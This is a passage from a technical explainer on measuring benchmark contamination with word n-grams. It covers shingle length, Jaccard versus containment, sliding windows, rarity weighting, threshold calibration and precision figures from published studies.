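Removing the stock shingles leaves the edited copy sharing three shingles out of eleven with the original, down from five shared shingles. The unrelated question now shares none, so any remaining overlap is informative. An exact copy scores 1 under all of these treatments.

Rarity weighting keeps every shingle but replaces counts with sums of weights. A common weight is log(total documents / documents containing the shingle). Suppose that, in a million documents, each stock shingle occurs in 10,000 and every other shingle in one. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 2 and 6. The unrelated questions share a weight of 4 out of 88, and the edited copy shares 22 out of 70 with the original. Unlike a list of banned phrases, this method doesn't need a cutoff between common and rare shingles. *Olmo 3* scores matches with weights of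 this kind.

Deleting stop words also removes the false match, but it acts like a larger n, as it did with the farmer sentences, and lowers the edited copy's similarity score more. The drop would be larger for a question made up mostly of short common words.

The idea of treating a stock phrase as a single word comes from work on Arabic. *Studying the History of the Arabic Language* (2018) used an algorithm that finds reused passages through four-word runs. The algorithm had worked well for Hebrew and Aramaic, where formulaic phrases seldom exceed three words, but in the Arabic corpus one four-word blessing on the Prophet Muhammad occurred more than five million times. The paper gave each of the 35,000 most frequent four-word runs its own code and treated it as one word, so that a match had to include wording beyond the formula. The case also suggests that n should be larger than the number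 of words in most stock phrases in the texts being compared. English exam questions have many stock phrases longer than three words.

All of these treatments need some way to recognise a common phrase, and raw frequency can mislead. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ignored any 13-word run that occurred in more than ten training documents, because inspection had shown that most such runs were legal boilerplate, well-known sayings and the like. But a famous benchmark question copied by a dozen websites would also exceed the limit, and the search would then ignore the item most likely to be contaminated.

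A better signal is whether the phrase appears in unrelated sources. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) looked for copying between research papers using seven-word runs. It linked papers that contained the same run and shared an author, and classed the run as a common phrase if this left at least four separate groups. Removing these runs shortened the index by only about 4%. Benchmarks allow a simpler version. A run that occurs in many different items is stock wording, however rare it is in the corpus, while one that occurs in a single item but on hundreds of web pages should be checked further.

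### The lengths in use and the reasons for them

Many contamination checks use 13 because GPT-3's did. The GPT-3 paper filtered the training data using 13-word runs from every benchmark, but when it measured the overlap afterwards, it chose n separately for each benchmark. It set n to the length that only 5% of the benchmark's items fell below, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary text, because shorter runs produced spurious matches, and a maximum of 13 "for performance reasons", meaning to limit computation. This gave 8 for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, 9 for the Winograd pronoun puzzles and 11 for the easier ARC science questions.

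*TinyGSM* (2023) followed the convention, and its counts show how much the choice of n matters for generated data. The dataset has 11 million distinct mathematics questions written by GPT models. The developers compared them with the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, after stripping out punctuation and numbers. They found 22 synthetic questions that shared a run of 13 words with the test set and about 38,000 that shared a run of eight. Some of the extra matches could be reworded test problems and others could be sentences that any such problem might contain, but the counts alone can't separate them. A developer who wants to find the reworded ones has to read or score about 38,000 candidates instead of 22.

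*Tmax* chooses 13-word shingles because, as those figures suggest, longer runs give fewer spurious matches. It found no overlap between its synthetic terminal tasks and two benchmarks, which rules out long verbatim copies in the task descriptions. The result is much weaker evidence against edited copies, since two well-placed changes are enough to hide a 30-word description from a 13-word search.

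The speech-language study, which used values of n from 6 to 13, deliberately kept all its false matches in the count to give a cautious estimate of how far contamination might have raised the scores. That is reasonable for recomputing a score without the flagged items, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a model's developer of training on the test. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence that shorter matches matter, as it found that looking only for runs longer than eight tokens missed items on which models had gained.

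A much smaller n produces more coincidental matches. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) traced the wording of songs and books through large training corpora, starting at five words because shorter runs recur so often by chance. Even with five-word runs, 98.6% of the works had at least one match somewhere in the main corpus. For one song released after the corpus was complete, about a fifth of the words were in matches of at least seven words, because its lyrics quote a poem from 1910.

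The best n also depends on the matching rule. Jha and colleagues, *TinyGSM* and *Tmax* count a single shared run of n words as a match. Under this rule, every run in a huge corpus is another chance for a false alarm, so n has to be large. A large n can still catch an edited copy because only one run has to be intact. If one word of a 30-word question is changed, a run of at least 15 words remains, so a 13-word search still finds the copy, although its Jaccard similarity at n = 13 may be only 0.16.

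With Jaccard similarity, one shared stock phrase raises the score slightly instead of deciding the result, so a small n is tolerable. A large n loses most of the evidence of copying when the text has been edited. Combining 13-word runs with a Jaccard threshold therefore loses the main advantage of each.

Two searches may not be comparable even if they use the same matching rule. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes this point about the overlap figures for GPT-3 and for C4, a large web corpus, which use different run lengths and normalisation.

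### Long runs still match by accident

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small Microsoft model for writing Python code, partly on about 880,000 short programming exercises written by GPT-3.5. They compared the exercises with the function descriptions in HumanEval and found four problems that shared a 13-word run with at least one exercise, but all four were false positives.

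In the pair they print, the HumanEval problem asks for the largest integer in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value. The exercise asks for the sum of the squared frequencies of the integers in a list. Both descriptions end with the same 15-word sentence, which defines an integer's frequency as the number of times it appears in the list. Any programmer might define the word that way, but the sentence contains three runs of 13 words, so a rule that requires only one shared run flags the pair.

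Jaccard similarity works better on this pair. The two descriptions share 12 of their 78 distinct four-word shingles, a similarity of 0.15. The two "which of the following" questions had about the same score, for the same reason.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* prints a contrasting pair. In a problem from AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, the average weight of ten oarsmen rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg, and the task is to find the new man's weight. In a problem from a public training set, the new man's weight is given as 71 kg and the unknown is the number of oarsmen. The second problem almost certainly derives from the first or from a common source. The two share 13-word runs, so a single-match rule treats them like the phi-1 pair. Their similarity at n = 4 is 0.29, about twice that of the phi-1 pair, and at n = 13 it is 0.16, compared with 0.04 for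 the phi-1 pair. Both lengths rank the two pairs correctly, but neither gives the derived problem a score near 1.

Some long matches are related to the item without being copies of it. The speech-language study found the words "substance filling the space between the lens and the retina of the eye" in both a trivia question and a generated definition of "vitreous". The definition does not reproduce the question, but it supplies the answer. In the GPT-3 paper, 94% of the items in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, shared a run of words with the training data. Every matching document contained the passage that the question was about, but not the questions or answers. A larger n would not have helped, because the passages themselves were copies.

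### Where four words work and where they don't

Four-word shingles are a sensible choice for comparing two texts by Jaccard similarity when the items run from about 20 words to a paragraph and the copies have only a few edits. A 30-word question scores 0.74 against a copy with one interior word replaced and 0.54 against a copy with two replaced, both well above the score for two questions that share only a short stock opening. With four separate replacements the score falls to 0.26, slightly below the score for the two oarsmen problems, so it no longer distinguishes an edited copy from a related problem.

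Shorter items need shorter runs or a different test. In a 12-word question, changing one word can lower the four-word score to 0.38. In a seven-word question, changing the middle word lowers it to 0. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) warns that n must suit the length of the test items, because runs of eight are impractical for sentences with fewer than eight words, while very short runs may carry no meaning. In *Latxa* (2024), a paper on a language model for Basque, half of the questions in one language-proficiency test have four words or fewer. The model's developers looked for the longest run of each item that occurred in the training data, rather than fixing n, and reported how often runs of each length matched. They expected high match rates for runs of one to five words because these are often common combinations.

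Runs of four words also work badly on function descriptions, formal statements and multiple-choice layouts unless the program discounts their stock wording. Discounting that wording helps more than raising n by one or two. For long documents copied almost whole, runs of eight or ten words detect nearly as much of the copying and produce fewer accidental matches.

A program can use more than one n-gram length. Phi-4's filter first looks for any shared 13-word run that is not on its list of common phrases. If it finds none, it measures the share of seven-word runs the two texts have in common. The first step catches a copied sentence, and the second can still catch a problem with scattered edits.

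Before searching, the developer can test several values of n on the benchmark itself by building each item's shingle set and counting the shingles that occur in more than one item. In a benchmark without duplicate questions, nearly all of these are stock phrases. If only a few four-word shingles repeat, n = 4 is long enough, and the developer can put those on an ignore list. If a large share repeat, as they would if every question opened with the same instruction, the developer should remove the instruction and count again.

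## A short question inside a long text

The examples so far compared texts of about the same length. Generated text is usually much longer than a benchmark question, so even an exact copy of the question gets a very low Jaccard similarity. Suppose a generated 400-word story includes, word for word, the 13-word sentence about the farmer's red hens. The story has 397 runs of four words and the sentence has ten. If no run repeats, the two share ten of 397 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.025. The two unrelated questions that began with "which of the following is" scored 0.125, five times as much.

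### How length limits the score

Call the question's shingle set A and the story's B. Because the story contains the whole question, every shingle in A is also in B. The intersection is therefore A, the union is B, and

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A|}{|B|}$$

No pair of sets with these sizes can score higher, because an intersection is never larger than the smaller set and a union is never smaller than the larger one. For the 13-word question, this ceiling falls quickly as the text around it grows:

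| Words in the text, including the question | Distinct shingles | Highest possible similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.77 |
| 26 | 23 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 47 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 97 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 397 | 0.025 |

A threshold of 0.8 would miss an exact copy with three words added at the end. Doubling the length of the text lowers the Jaccard similarity as much as changing "red" to "brown" did when the two sentences were compared on their own.

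The formula is working as intended here, since Broder designed it to find near-duplicate web pages and a story is not a near-duplicate of one of its sentences. But someone checking for contamination wants to know whether the story contains the sentence at all.

The low score also means that a MinHash search will almost certainly miss the pair. With 20 bands of five numbers, the story and the question have about one chance in five million of becoming a candidate pair. Looking up the benchmark's shingles in the text avoids this problem.

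A developer can sometimes shorten the text instead. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia language models, describes removing each dataset's boilerplate and comparing benchmark questions only with the user's side of a training conversation, or with the prompt alone. This helps when the copied question is the prompt, but it does not check for questions that the model repeats in its reply.

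### Containment, which some papers call "jaccard"

Containment divides the shared shingles by the question's shingles alone:

$$C(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

The story contains all ten of the question's shingles, so containment is 1, and it would still be 1 if the story were 40,000 words long. Containment also falls more slowly than Jaccard similarity when the copy is edited. If an edit changes c of the question's m shingles, containment is (m − c)/m, while Jaccard similarity for texts of equal length is (m − c)/(m + c). When "brown" replaces "red", these are 0.60 and 0.43.

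The *Nemotron* developers use this measure with runs of 8 and 13 words. At those lengths, the score is coarse for short questions. A 13-word question has only one run of 13 words, so its score at that length can only be 0 or 1.

The name causes some confusion. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, reviewed how the developers of seven earlier models had measured overlap, and sorted the methods into three:

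- Binary overlap is 1 if any run of n tokens from the test example occurs in the training data, and 0 otherwise.
- "Jaccard overlap" is the share of the example's n-grams that occur in the training data.
- Token overlap is the share of the example's tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram.

Their "jaccard" divides by only the test example's n-grams, so it is containment. A true Jaccard similarity between one question and a whole training corpus would divide by billions of n-grams and be almost zero for every question. Readers of a contamination report that gives a "Jaccard" figure should therefore check what the developers divided by.

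Zhang and colleagues illustrate the measures with the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics" and runs of three words. Three of its ten runs occur in the imagined training data: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". The first two overlap and cover four words between them, and the last covers three more, so seven of the twelve words count towards token overlap. The table adds the same calculation for the two farmer sentences with runs of four:

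| Measure | Example sentence, n = 3 | Red and brown hens, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary overlap | 1 | 1 |
| "Jaccard overlap" (containment) | 3/10 = 0.30 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Token overlap | 7/12 = 0.58 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| True Jaccard similarity | depends on the other text | 6/14 = 0.43 |

Token overlap falls less than the other graded measures when a copied question is altered. In the farmer sentence, every word except the colour still belongs to an intact run, so the score is close to 1. Token overlap also gives higher scores to coincidental matches. A single matching run of four words gives a 13-word question a containment of 0.10 but a token overlap of 0.31. Meta used token overlap with runs of eight for Llama 3, and *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, uses it with runs of five.

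*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* raises the question of whether an item's partial appearance should count as contamination and, if so, how to define "partial". These measures define it differently. At a threshold of 0.8, token overlap would flag the brown-hens copy, but containment would not.

### Phrases that add up across a long text

Adding text to a document can raise its containment score but never lower it. The question "Which of the following is the main ingredient of traditional Japanese miso?" has nine shingles. A long cookery text might contain "which of the following is the" in a quiz about knives, "is the main ingredient of" in a recipe for hummus, and "of traditional Japanese miso" in a chapter on soup. These phrases contain six of the nine shingles, so containment is 0.67 even though the question never appears in the text. They also include every word of the question,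 so token overlap is 1.

One remedy is to compare the question with a piece of the text that is no longer than the question. If the question has L words, the program slides a window of L words along the text, computes the Jaccard similarity at each position and keeps the highest value:

$$J_{\text{window}}=\max_i\, J\big(A,\ \text{shingles of words } i \text{ to } i+L-1\big)$$

Moving the window by one word removes one run and adds another, so the program can update the score without starting again.

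Another remedy is to find the longest run of consecutive words that the two texts share and divide its length by L. The next table gives the scores for the miso question in four texts of 400 words each. Measures that use fixed-length runs use runs of four words. The edited copy has "chief" in place of "main".

| What the text contains | Jaccard | Containment | Token overlap | Best window | Longest run |
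|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited copy | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| The three cookery phrases, far apart | 0.02 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "Which of the following is" only | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The cookery text scores higher than the edited copy on both containment and token overlap. The two tie on longest run, at six words each. The edited copy scores clearly higher only on the window measure, because the scattered phrases in the cookery text never fall inside the same twelve words.

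Windows produce fewer false matches but don't eliminate them. A 400-word text has 389 windows of twelve words, and any of them could match by coincidence. A false match requires several phrases from the question to appear close together, so the risk grows much more slowly with text length than it does under containment.

Windows also miss some real copies. If a model writes the first six words of the miso question, adds a 20-word aside, and then writes the other six, the best window holds only half the question and scores 0.20, while containment is 0.67. This broken copy gets the same containment, token overlap, window score and longest run as the cookery text, so somebody would have to read both passages to tell them apart. Computing containment inside a window two or three times as long as the question is a useful compromise, because it leaves room for an interruption and still excludes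 phrases from other pages.

Moving the window several words at a time saves computation, but the window may not line up with the copy. With steps of six words, the nearest window may start three words too early or too late, and an exact copy of the miso question then scores only 0.50. *Nemotron* handles this with overlapping windows. It compares the windows' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and takes the highest similarity over all pairs of windows from the question and the training text. Each window is 512 bytes long and a new one starts every 256 bytes, so any passage of up to 256 bytes, or about 40 English words, lies entirely inside at least one window.

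Long stock phrases can cause false matches when the test relies on the longest shared run. Zhang and colleagues list overlaps they found between test sets and the Pile, a large public training corpus. One is a 14-word question stem from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, which begins "Which one of the following could be". Others are the full name of a New York court and a Python list of the alphabet. A rule that flags any shared run of 13 words would flag the LSAT stem. Dividing the run's length by the question's length helps, because 14 words are only 18% of an 80-word question. The stem's presence still suggests that the corpus contains LSAT questions or something like them.

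OpenAI's check for GPT-4, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, applies the same idea to samples of each test example. The developers removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character pieces of each example, and counted a match if any piece occurred in the training data. An exact copy always matches, but an edited copy matches only if at least one of the three pieces avoids the edits.

For its Qwen2 models, Alibaba added a rule based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Alibaba removed a training text if, in addition to the n-gram match, the subsequence had at least 13 tokens and at least 60% of the length of the shorter text. Allowing gaps makes the measure much less sensitive to scattered edits. The two sentences about the train have no four-word run in common, but they share 12 of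 their 15 words in order, a ratio of 0.80. They are still one word short of Alibaba's minimum. Without the n-gram match, the rule would be risky with long documents, because words such as "the", "of" and "a" occur in almost any order in a long enough text.

Dividing by the shorter text's shingle count also works when the benchmark item is the longer text. If a generated text consists of 20 consecutive words from a 300-word item, it contains 17 of the item's 297 shingles, so the item's containment is 0.06. Dividing by the generated text's 17 shingles gives 1. But a generated text that consists only of "which of the following is" would also score 1 against any item containing that phrase, so this version needs a minimum length, such as Alibaba's 13 tokens.

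Some checks compare each item with the whole training corpus as a single set, so matching phrases from millions of documents add up. A high score is therefore weak evidence of copying, but a low score is more convincing evidence against it. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on language models for Armenian, uses this method to check a suspicious result, in which one model answered all 50 questions in a science test correctly. None of the questions shared an 8-gram with the training corpus. Fifteen shared at least one 5-gram, and the highest containment was 5.9%, equivalent to one match out of 17. No single document can contain more of a question than the whole corpus does, so these figures rule out a nearly verbatim copy of any of the 50.

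### Answers too short to compare

An answer that is a single letter or number is too short to shingle and easily matches by chance. Almost any long text contains a 7, and a random letter from A to D is the correct option a quarter of the time. A matching answer is therefore evidence of copying only when it appears next to its question.

*Infini-gram mini* leaves answers out and searches for the question, which is usually long enough to identify the item. For reading-comprehension benchmarks it searches for the passage instead, but a corpus can contain a passage without its questions, as GPT-3's training data did for DROP.

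Ignoring the answer also loses information, because a document with a question and its solution is a more serious leak than one with the question alone. But joining a very short answer to its question before shingling works badly. If the farmer sentence is the question and 7, the number of hens remaining, is the answer, appending "7" adds only one shingle out of eleven, "them on monday 7". That shingle matches only if the generated text has the number immediately after "Monday", so a text that continues "Answer: 7" doesn't match it.

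Zhang and colleagues instead score the question and the reference separately, using 13-grams. They call an overlap "possible" if either part has any match, and "likely" if both parts have a token overlap of at least 0.8. Taken literally, the "likely" rule can never apply to an item whose reference is one number, because that reference is too short to contain a 13-gram.

### How Olmo 3's tool scores an item

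The Allen Institute's decon program combines containment with a flexible window and separate scores for an item's question, answer and passage. *Olmo 3* describes the method in an appendix. Each item must have a question, but the answer and passage are optional. The program indexes the n-grams of the questions before the scan.

During the scan, the program looks up n-grams from the training document at intervals. When it finds one in the index, it searches outwards from that point in both directions. It keeps a list of the items that the first n-gram matched and records which other n-grams from each item it finds. It drops an item after 11 misses and stops when the list is empty or the document ends. The matched stretch of text therefore grows to fit the copy, and the program doesn't count phrases from distant pages together. With the default n-grams of five tokens, one replaced word causes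 five misses, and the search continues past it. With the eight-token n-grams that *K2-Horizon* uses, the same edit causes eight misses, which leaves fewer for another edit nearby before the program drops the item.

Some n-grams are so common in benchmarks that matching one is unlikely to lead to a real copy. The program does not expand from these matches, but reads on one token at a time until it reaches a miss or a rarer match.

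The question's score is containment with rare n-grams weighted more heavily. If T is the set of n-grams in the matched stretch, Q the set in the benchmark question and w(x) the weight of n-gram x, then

$$O=\frac{\sum_{x\in T\cap Q} w(x)}{\sum_{x\in Q} w(x)}$$

The earlier miso example gives each stock shingle a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 6. With these weights, a text that shares only "which of the following is" scores 4/46, or 0.09, instead of 0.22. The edited copy's score drops less, from 0.56 to 0.48.

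The program then adjusts O for length, but the documentation is inconsistent about how. The stated aim is to require stronger matches from short texts, yet the printed formula leaves O unchanged up to 20 tokens and reduces it gradually to 80% at 50 tokens and above, which makes long texts harder to flag. The setting name "perfect_match_decay_start" suggests that the factor belongs to the required score instead, so that texts of up to 20 tokens need a perfect match and texts of 50 or more need a score of 0.8. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check the code.

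Only candidates with a high enough question score go on to the full calculation, which combines the parts with these weights:

| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 | – | – |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The answer must appear near the matched question. The program checks for the exact tokens of a short answer and uses weighted n-gram overlap for a long one. The passage must also be within a set distance, but matching it counts for little because it often comes from a reference work that the training data may contain for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

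These weights change when the question is short. If the question has N distinct n-grams and N is less than 20, the program multiplies its weight by

$$0.5+0.5\,\frac{N}{20}$$

and moves the remainder to the other parts. The farmer sentence has nine runs of five words, so the multiplier is 0.725 and the question's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.54. If the whole remainder goes to the answer, the answer's weight rises to 0.46. An exact copy of the sentence without the answer then scores 0.54. The brown-hens version, which keeps four of the nine runs, scores 0.70 if a 7 stands nearby, assuming equal weights for all runs. That order seems wrong, because a single digit is weak evidence and a 13-word verbatim match is not. A final penalty partly compensates by scaling down the scores of items with few tokens in total, although it never reduces a perfect score.

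*IronLLM* describes a simpler relative of this method. It also uses runs of five tokens weighted by rarity, and its score is

$$0.75\times\text{question overlap}+0.25\times\text{answer overlap}$$

The weights don't depend on the question's length. The developers check pairs that score above 0.3 further, and treat a pair as contaminated if its score reaches 0.8 or its answer overlap alone reaches 0.5. An exact copy of the question without its answer scores 0.75, which is below the automatic limit, so it falls under the special rules and manual inspection that the developers use for borderline cases.

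Any such weighting requires judging how bad it is to leak a question without its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids choosing weights by requiring every part to match exactly.

### From many pair scores to one figure

Checking 1,000 benchmark items against 10,000 generated texts produces ten million pair scores, which developers have to reduce to a few numbers for a report. They usually start by taking a maximum, because one text is enough to leak an item. They can keep each item's highest score to see how much of the benchmark has leaked, or each text's highest score to see which texts to remove. *Optimsyn* does the latter and removes every example whose highest score exceeds a threshold.

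The developer can then report the highest of these maxima, their mean, or the share above a threshold. Suppose a set of 10,000 texts contains one exact copy of a benchmark item and no other matches. The mean of the texts' maxima is 1/10,000, or 0.0001, and would round to zero in most tables. The summaries can disagree in other ways too:

| Highest scores of 10,000 texts | Maximum | Mean | Share at 0.8 or above |
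|---|---|---|---|
| One text at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 500 texts at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Every text at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |

The maximum score doesn't show whether there is one copy or 500. The mean can be the same for 500 copies as for slight overlap in stock phrases across many texts, so the low mean that *CHIMERA* reports for its synthetic data is compatible with a handful of exact copies. The share of texts above a threshold separates all three cases but leaves out texts that score just below it. Reporting the maximum together with the number of texts above two or three thresholds gives readers most of what they need.

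A median is even less sensitive than a mean. *From Zero to Hero* reports a median containment of zero and a maximum of 5.9% for its 50 questions. The median would still have been zero if the training data had held exact copies of 24 of the questions, so the maximum is the figure that supports the developers' conclusion.

The contamination rate also depends on whether it is calculated over documents or benchmark questions. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a training corpus of filtered web text, reports a decon scan of about 62 million documents that flagged 243, or about four in a million. For MMLU alone, the scan found 117 contaminated documents and 322 contaminated benchmark entries, since one web page can reproduce several questions. If those entries are all different, they make up about 2% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. The share of documents is relevant to how much data the developers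 had to delete, but the effect on a benchmark score depends on the share of questions.

Publishing a score for every item would let readers choose their own summary. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers run a shared script on their private training data and release the item scores, which outsiders could then combine. Scanning the corpus takes most of the computation, and trying another summary afterwards adds almost none. Nearly all the developers they spoke to were willing to share these scores, provided they did not have to identify the items or reveal the matching text.

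## Setting a threshold and reading a match

The program flags a pair when its similarity score is at or above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more edited copies but also flags more coincidental matches. Anyone who has stored the scores can try another threshold in seconds, but changing n means repeating the search.

The share of questions flagged can depend heavily on the threshold. In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 350 chemistry questions with about 5,000 texts from three other chemistry datasets, looking for shared runs of at least four words. A threshold of 0.5 flagged 191 questions (54.57%), 0.6 flagged 61, 0.7 flagged 13, and 0.8 flagged only one (0.3%). Their score appears to be the length of the shared phrase divided by eight, because the printed examples have four words at 0.5 and seven words at 0.8. These examples are stock phrases such as "calculate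 the number of", and even the seven-word match is only "the pH of the solution after the". Xie, Wang and colleagues checked the matches and concluded that these were not contamination, so the percentages do not seem to measure copying.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

The 2008 information-retrieval textbook that popularised four-word shingles gives 0.9 as an example of a Jaccard threshold for near-duplicate web pages. A page of 1,000 words can have 13 scattered words replaced and still reach 0.9. A 30-word question can't have even one interior word replaced. The next table gives the largest number of single-word replacements, spaced well apart, that a copy can contain before its four-word similarity falls below the threshold:

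| Words in the question | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 120 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

These figures assume that the program compares the question with a stretch of text of the same length, not with a whole document.

A fixed threshold is much stricter for short questions than for long ones. Short questions are also more likely to match by coincidence, which is a reason to make their threshold stricter still. *K2-Horizon* sensibly requires short items to match more closely than long ones, but this makes its scoring rule unlikely to catch a short question that somebody has edited.

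The threshold also depends on what the score measures. The single-match rule in *Tmax* amounts to a threshold just above zero. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* lists the rules used for several earlier model releases. Google's PaLM developers counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its n-grams occurred in the training data. Meta counted matching tokens for Llama 2 and reported some results at 80% and others at 20%. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a paper on a search engine for very large corpora, uses a threshold of 0.8 on a score computed from an item's ten-token pieces. None of these thresholds applies to a Jaccard similarity, and the same value of 0.8 can mean quite different amounts of copying in different reports.

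The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer who only has to delete a few documents out of millions can set a low threshold and accept many false matches. Someone who wants to accuse another company of training on a test needs a higher threshold that produces fewer false matches.

### Calibrating on clean pairs and planted copies

A developer can set a threshold by measuring the program's scores for pairs already known to be clean or copied, instead of borrowing one. This requires clean pairs, in which no copying can have taken place, and copies that the developer has planted.

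Clean pairs should resemble the texts in the real search. Comparing benchmark questions with novels would give very low scores and make almost any threshold look safe. It is better to compare the generated text with a benchmark in the same subject and format that was released after the text was written, since the text cannot have copied it. The developer can also remove duplicates from one benchmark and compare its remaining items. These pairs are a harder test because they share the benchmark's stock wording.

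A recently published control may still contain text the model has seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tests whether models have memorised books, and uses books published after a model's training as controls. Some passages in these newer books quoted older text that the model could have seen. The researchers removed those passages and set the threshold from the highest score among the rest. A new benchmark needs the same check, since its questions may come from old exams.

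To make the planted copies, the developer takes real benchmark items, leaves some unchanged, and replaces one, two, three or more words in others. The edits should include inserted words, changed numbers and reordered options as well as synonyms, because each lowers the score by a different amount. It is best to put the copies inside generated documents of ordinary length and run the whole program on them, because this also tests the normalisation, the index and the windows, any of which can lose a copy before the threshold is applied.

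Suppose a developer does this with 30-word questions, four-word shingles and windows as long as the question, and the highest score among the clean pairs is 0.31. The planted copies score 1 with no edits, 0.74 with one replacement, 0.54 with two, 0.38 with three and 0.26 with four. A threshold of 0.35 would catch copies with up to three replacements and flag none of the clean pairs. Raising it to 0.5 would leave a wider margin against coincidental matches but miss the copies with three replacements. No threshold would catch the copies with four replacements without also flagging at least one clean pair.

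With 12-word questions, the two distributions may overlap much sooner, because replacing one word lowers the score to 0.38. If some clean pairs also score 0.4, the developer has to choose between missing copies with one edit and reading the false matches by hand, so it makes sense to calibrate the threshold separately for short and long items.

A developer can also choose the threshold by first deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. *SynthSentry* (2026) does this for a different task, detecting whether a corpus contains model-written text. It repeatedly draws samples from a pool of clean text to estimate the score that clean text would exceed with no more than a stated probability, and uses that score as the threshold. The pool is separate from the texts that define what "clean" looks like, because using the same texts for both would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.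 Similarly, a developer who builds a list of stock phrases from one group of clean texts should measure false matches on another.

The false-positive rate per pair has to be very small. If one clean pair in a million exceeds the threshold, a search of ten million pairs produces about ten false matches. If the search also flags five real copies, only about a third of the flagged pairs are real.

A few hundred clean pairs are far too few to estimate a false-match rate of one in a million. If N independent clean pairs produce no false match, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so showing that it is under one in a million takes about three million pairs. Comparing that many pairs takes little compute, but pairs that share an item or a prompt template aren't independent, so the calibration should use many different items and templates.

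Human labels can replace planted copies when contamination is common. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) studies fact-checking benchmarks, where the issue is whether a supposedly new claim repeats an older one. Two trained annotators labelled 180 randomly chosen claims as contaminated or not and settled their disagreements. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 and chose 0.6 for their measures of similarity in meaning, based on agreement with the labels. Labelling a random sample of this size wouldn't work for a search in which one document in 100,000 contains a benchmark item, because 180 random documents would probably contain no copies, and a program that never flagged anything would then agree with every label.

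### How many flagged pairs were real

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that a human reader accepts as real matches. The largest early measurement for shingles comes from web search. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, ran Broder's method on 1.6 billion distinct pages, using eight-word shingles and the filter described earlier, which requires at least two of six groups of MinHash numbers to agree. A human evaluator checked 1,910 of the flagged pairs, accepted 38% as near-duplicates, rejected 53%, and could not decide on the rest.

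Henzinger compared this with a method by Moses Charikar that ignores word order. It assigns each word a random string of plus and minus ones, adds up the strings for all the words on a page, and keeps only the sign of each sum. Two pages match if at least 372 of their 384 signs agree. Henzinger chose this threshold so that both methods found roughly the same number of correct pairs. Charikar's method had a precision of 0.50.

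Most of the errors were pairs of pages from the same website. Broder's method had a precision of 0.86 for pairs from different sites and 0.34 for pairs from the same site, and 92% of its pairs were from the same site. Pages on the same site often share menus and other standard text and differ only in the main item. One gene database supplied 19% of a large sample of flagged pairs, and the evaluator rejected every pair they checked from it. Its pages had 200 to 400 words and differed in 10 to 30 consecutive words. Two 300-word pages that differ in 20 consecutive words have an eight-word Jaccard similarity of about 0.83, so even an exact calculation with a threshold of 0.8 would flag them.

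Prompt templates can cause the same problem in generated data, so a developer should measure precision separately for each source or template. One overall figure can hide a source whose matches are nearly all false.

Henzinger's counts also show what a stricter threshold would have cost. This table combines the evaluator's verdicts for each level of agreement:

| Groups that must agree | Precision | Correct pairs kept |
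|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.38 | 100% |
| 3 or more | 0.55 | 66% |
| 4 or more | 0.66 | 44% |
| 5 or more | 0.77 | 26% |
| All 6 | 0.85 | 12% |

Requiring all six groups to agree more than doubles the precision but loses seven of every eight correct pairs. Adding a second test that makes different mistakes can help more than raising the threshold on the first. Henzinger got a better result by combining the two methods, reaching a precision of 0.79 while keeping 79% of the correct pairs that Broder's method had found.

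These precision figures depend on a narrow definition of a correct pair. The evaluator mostly accepted pairs of pages that differed only in details such as a date, a visitor count or a web address. Someone looking for edited benchmark questions would accept larger differences. Henzinger also couldn't measure recall, the share of all real near-duplicates that a method finds, because nobody could list every near-duplicate among 1.6 billion pages. A developer who plants copies can measure recall, at least for the kinds of edit they plant.

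A later study measured a different kind of error. For a 1.3-trillion-token training corpus, Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda*, removed duplicates using 13-word shingles and MinHash signatures of 128 numbers. They calculated the following error rates for their two thresholds:

| Jaccard threshold | Bands | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
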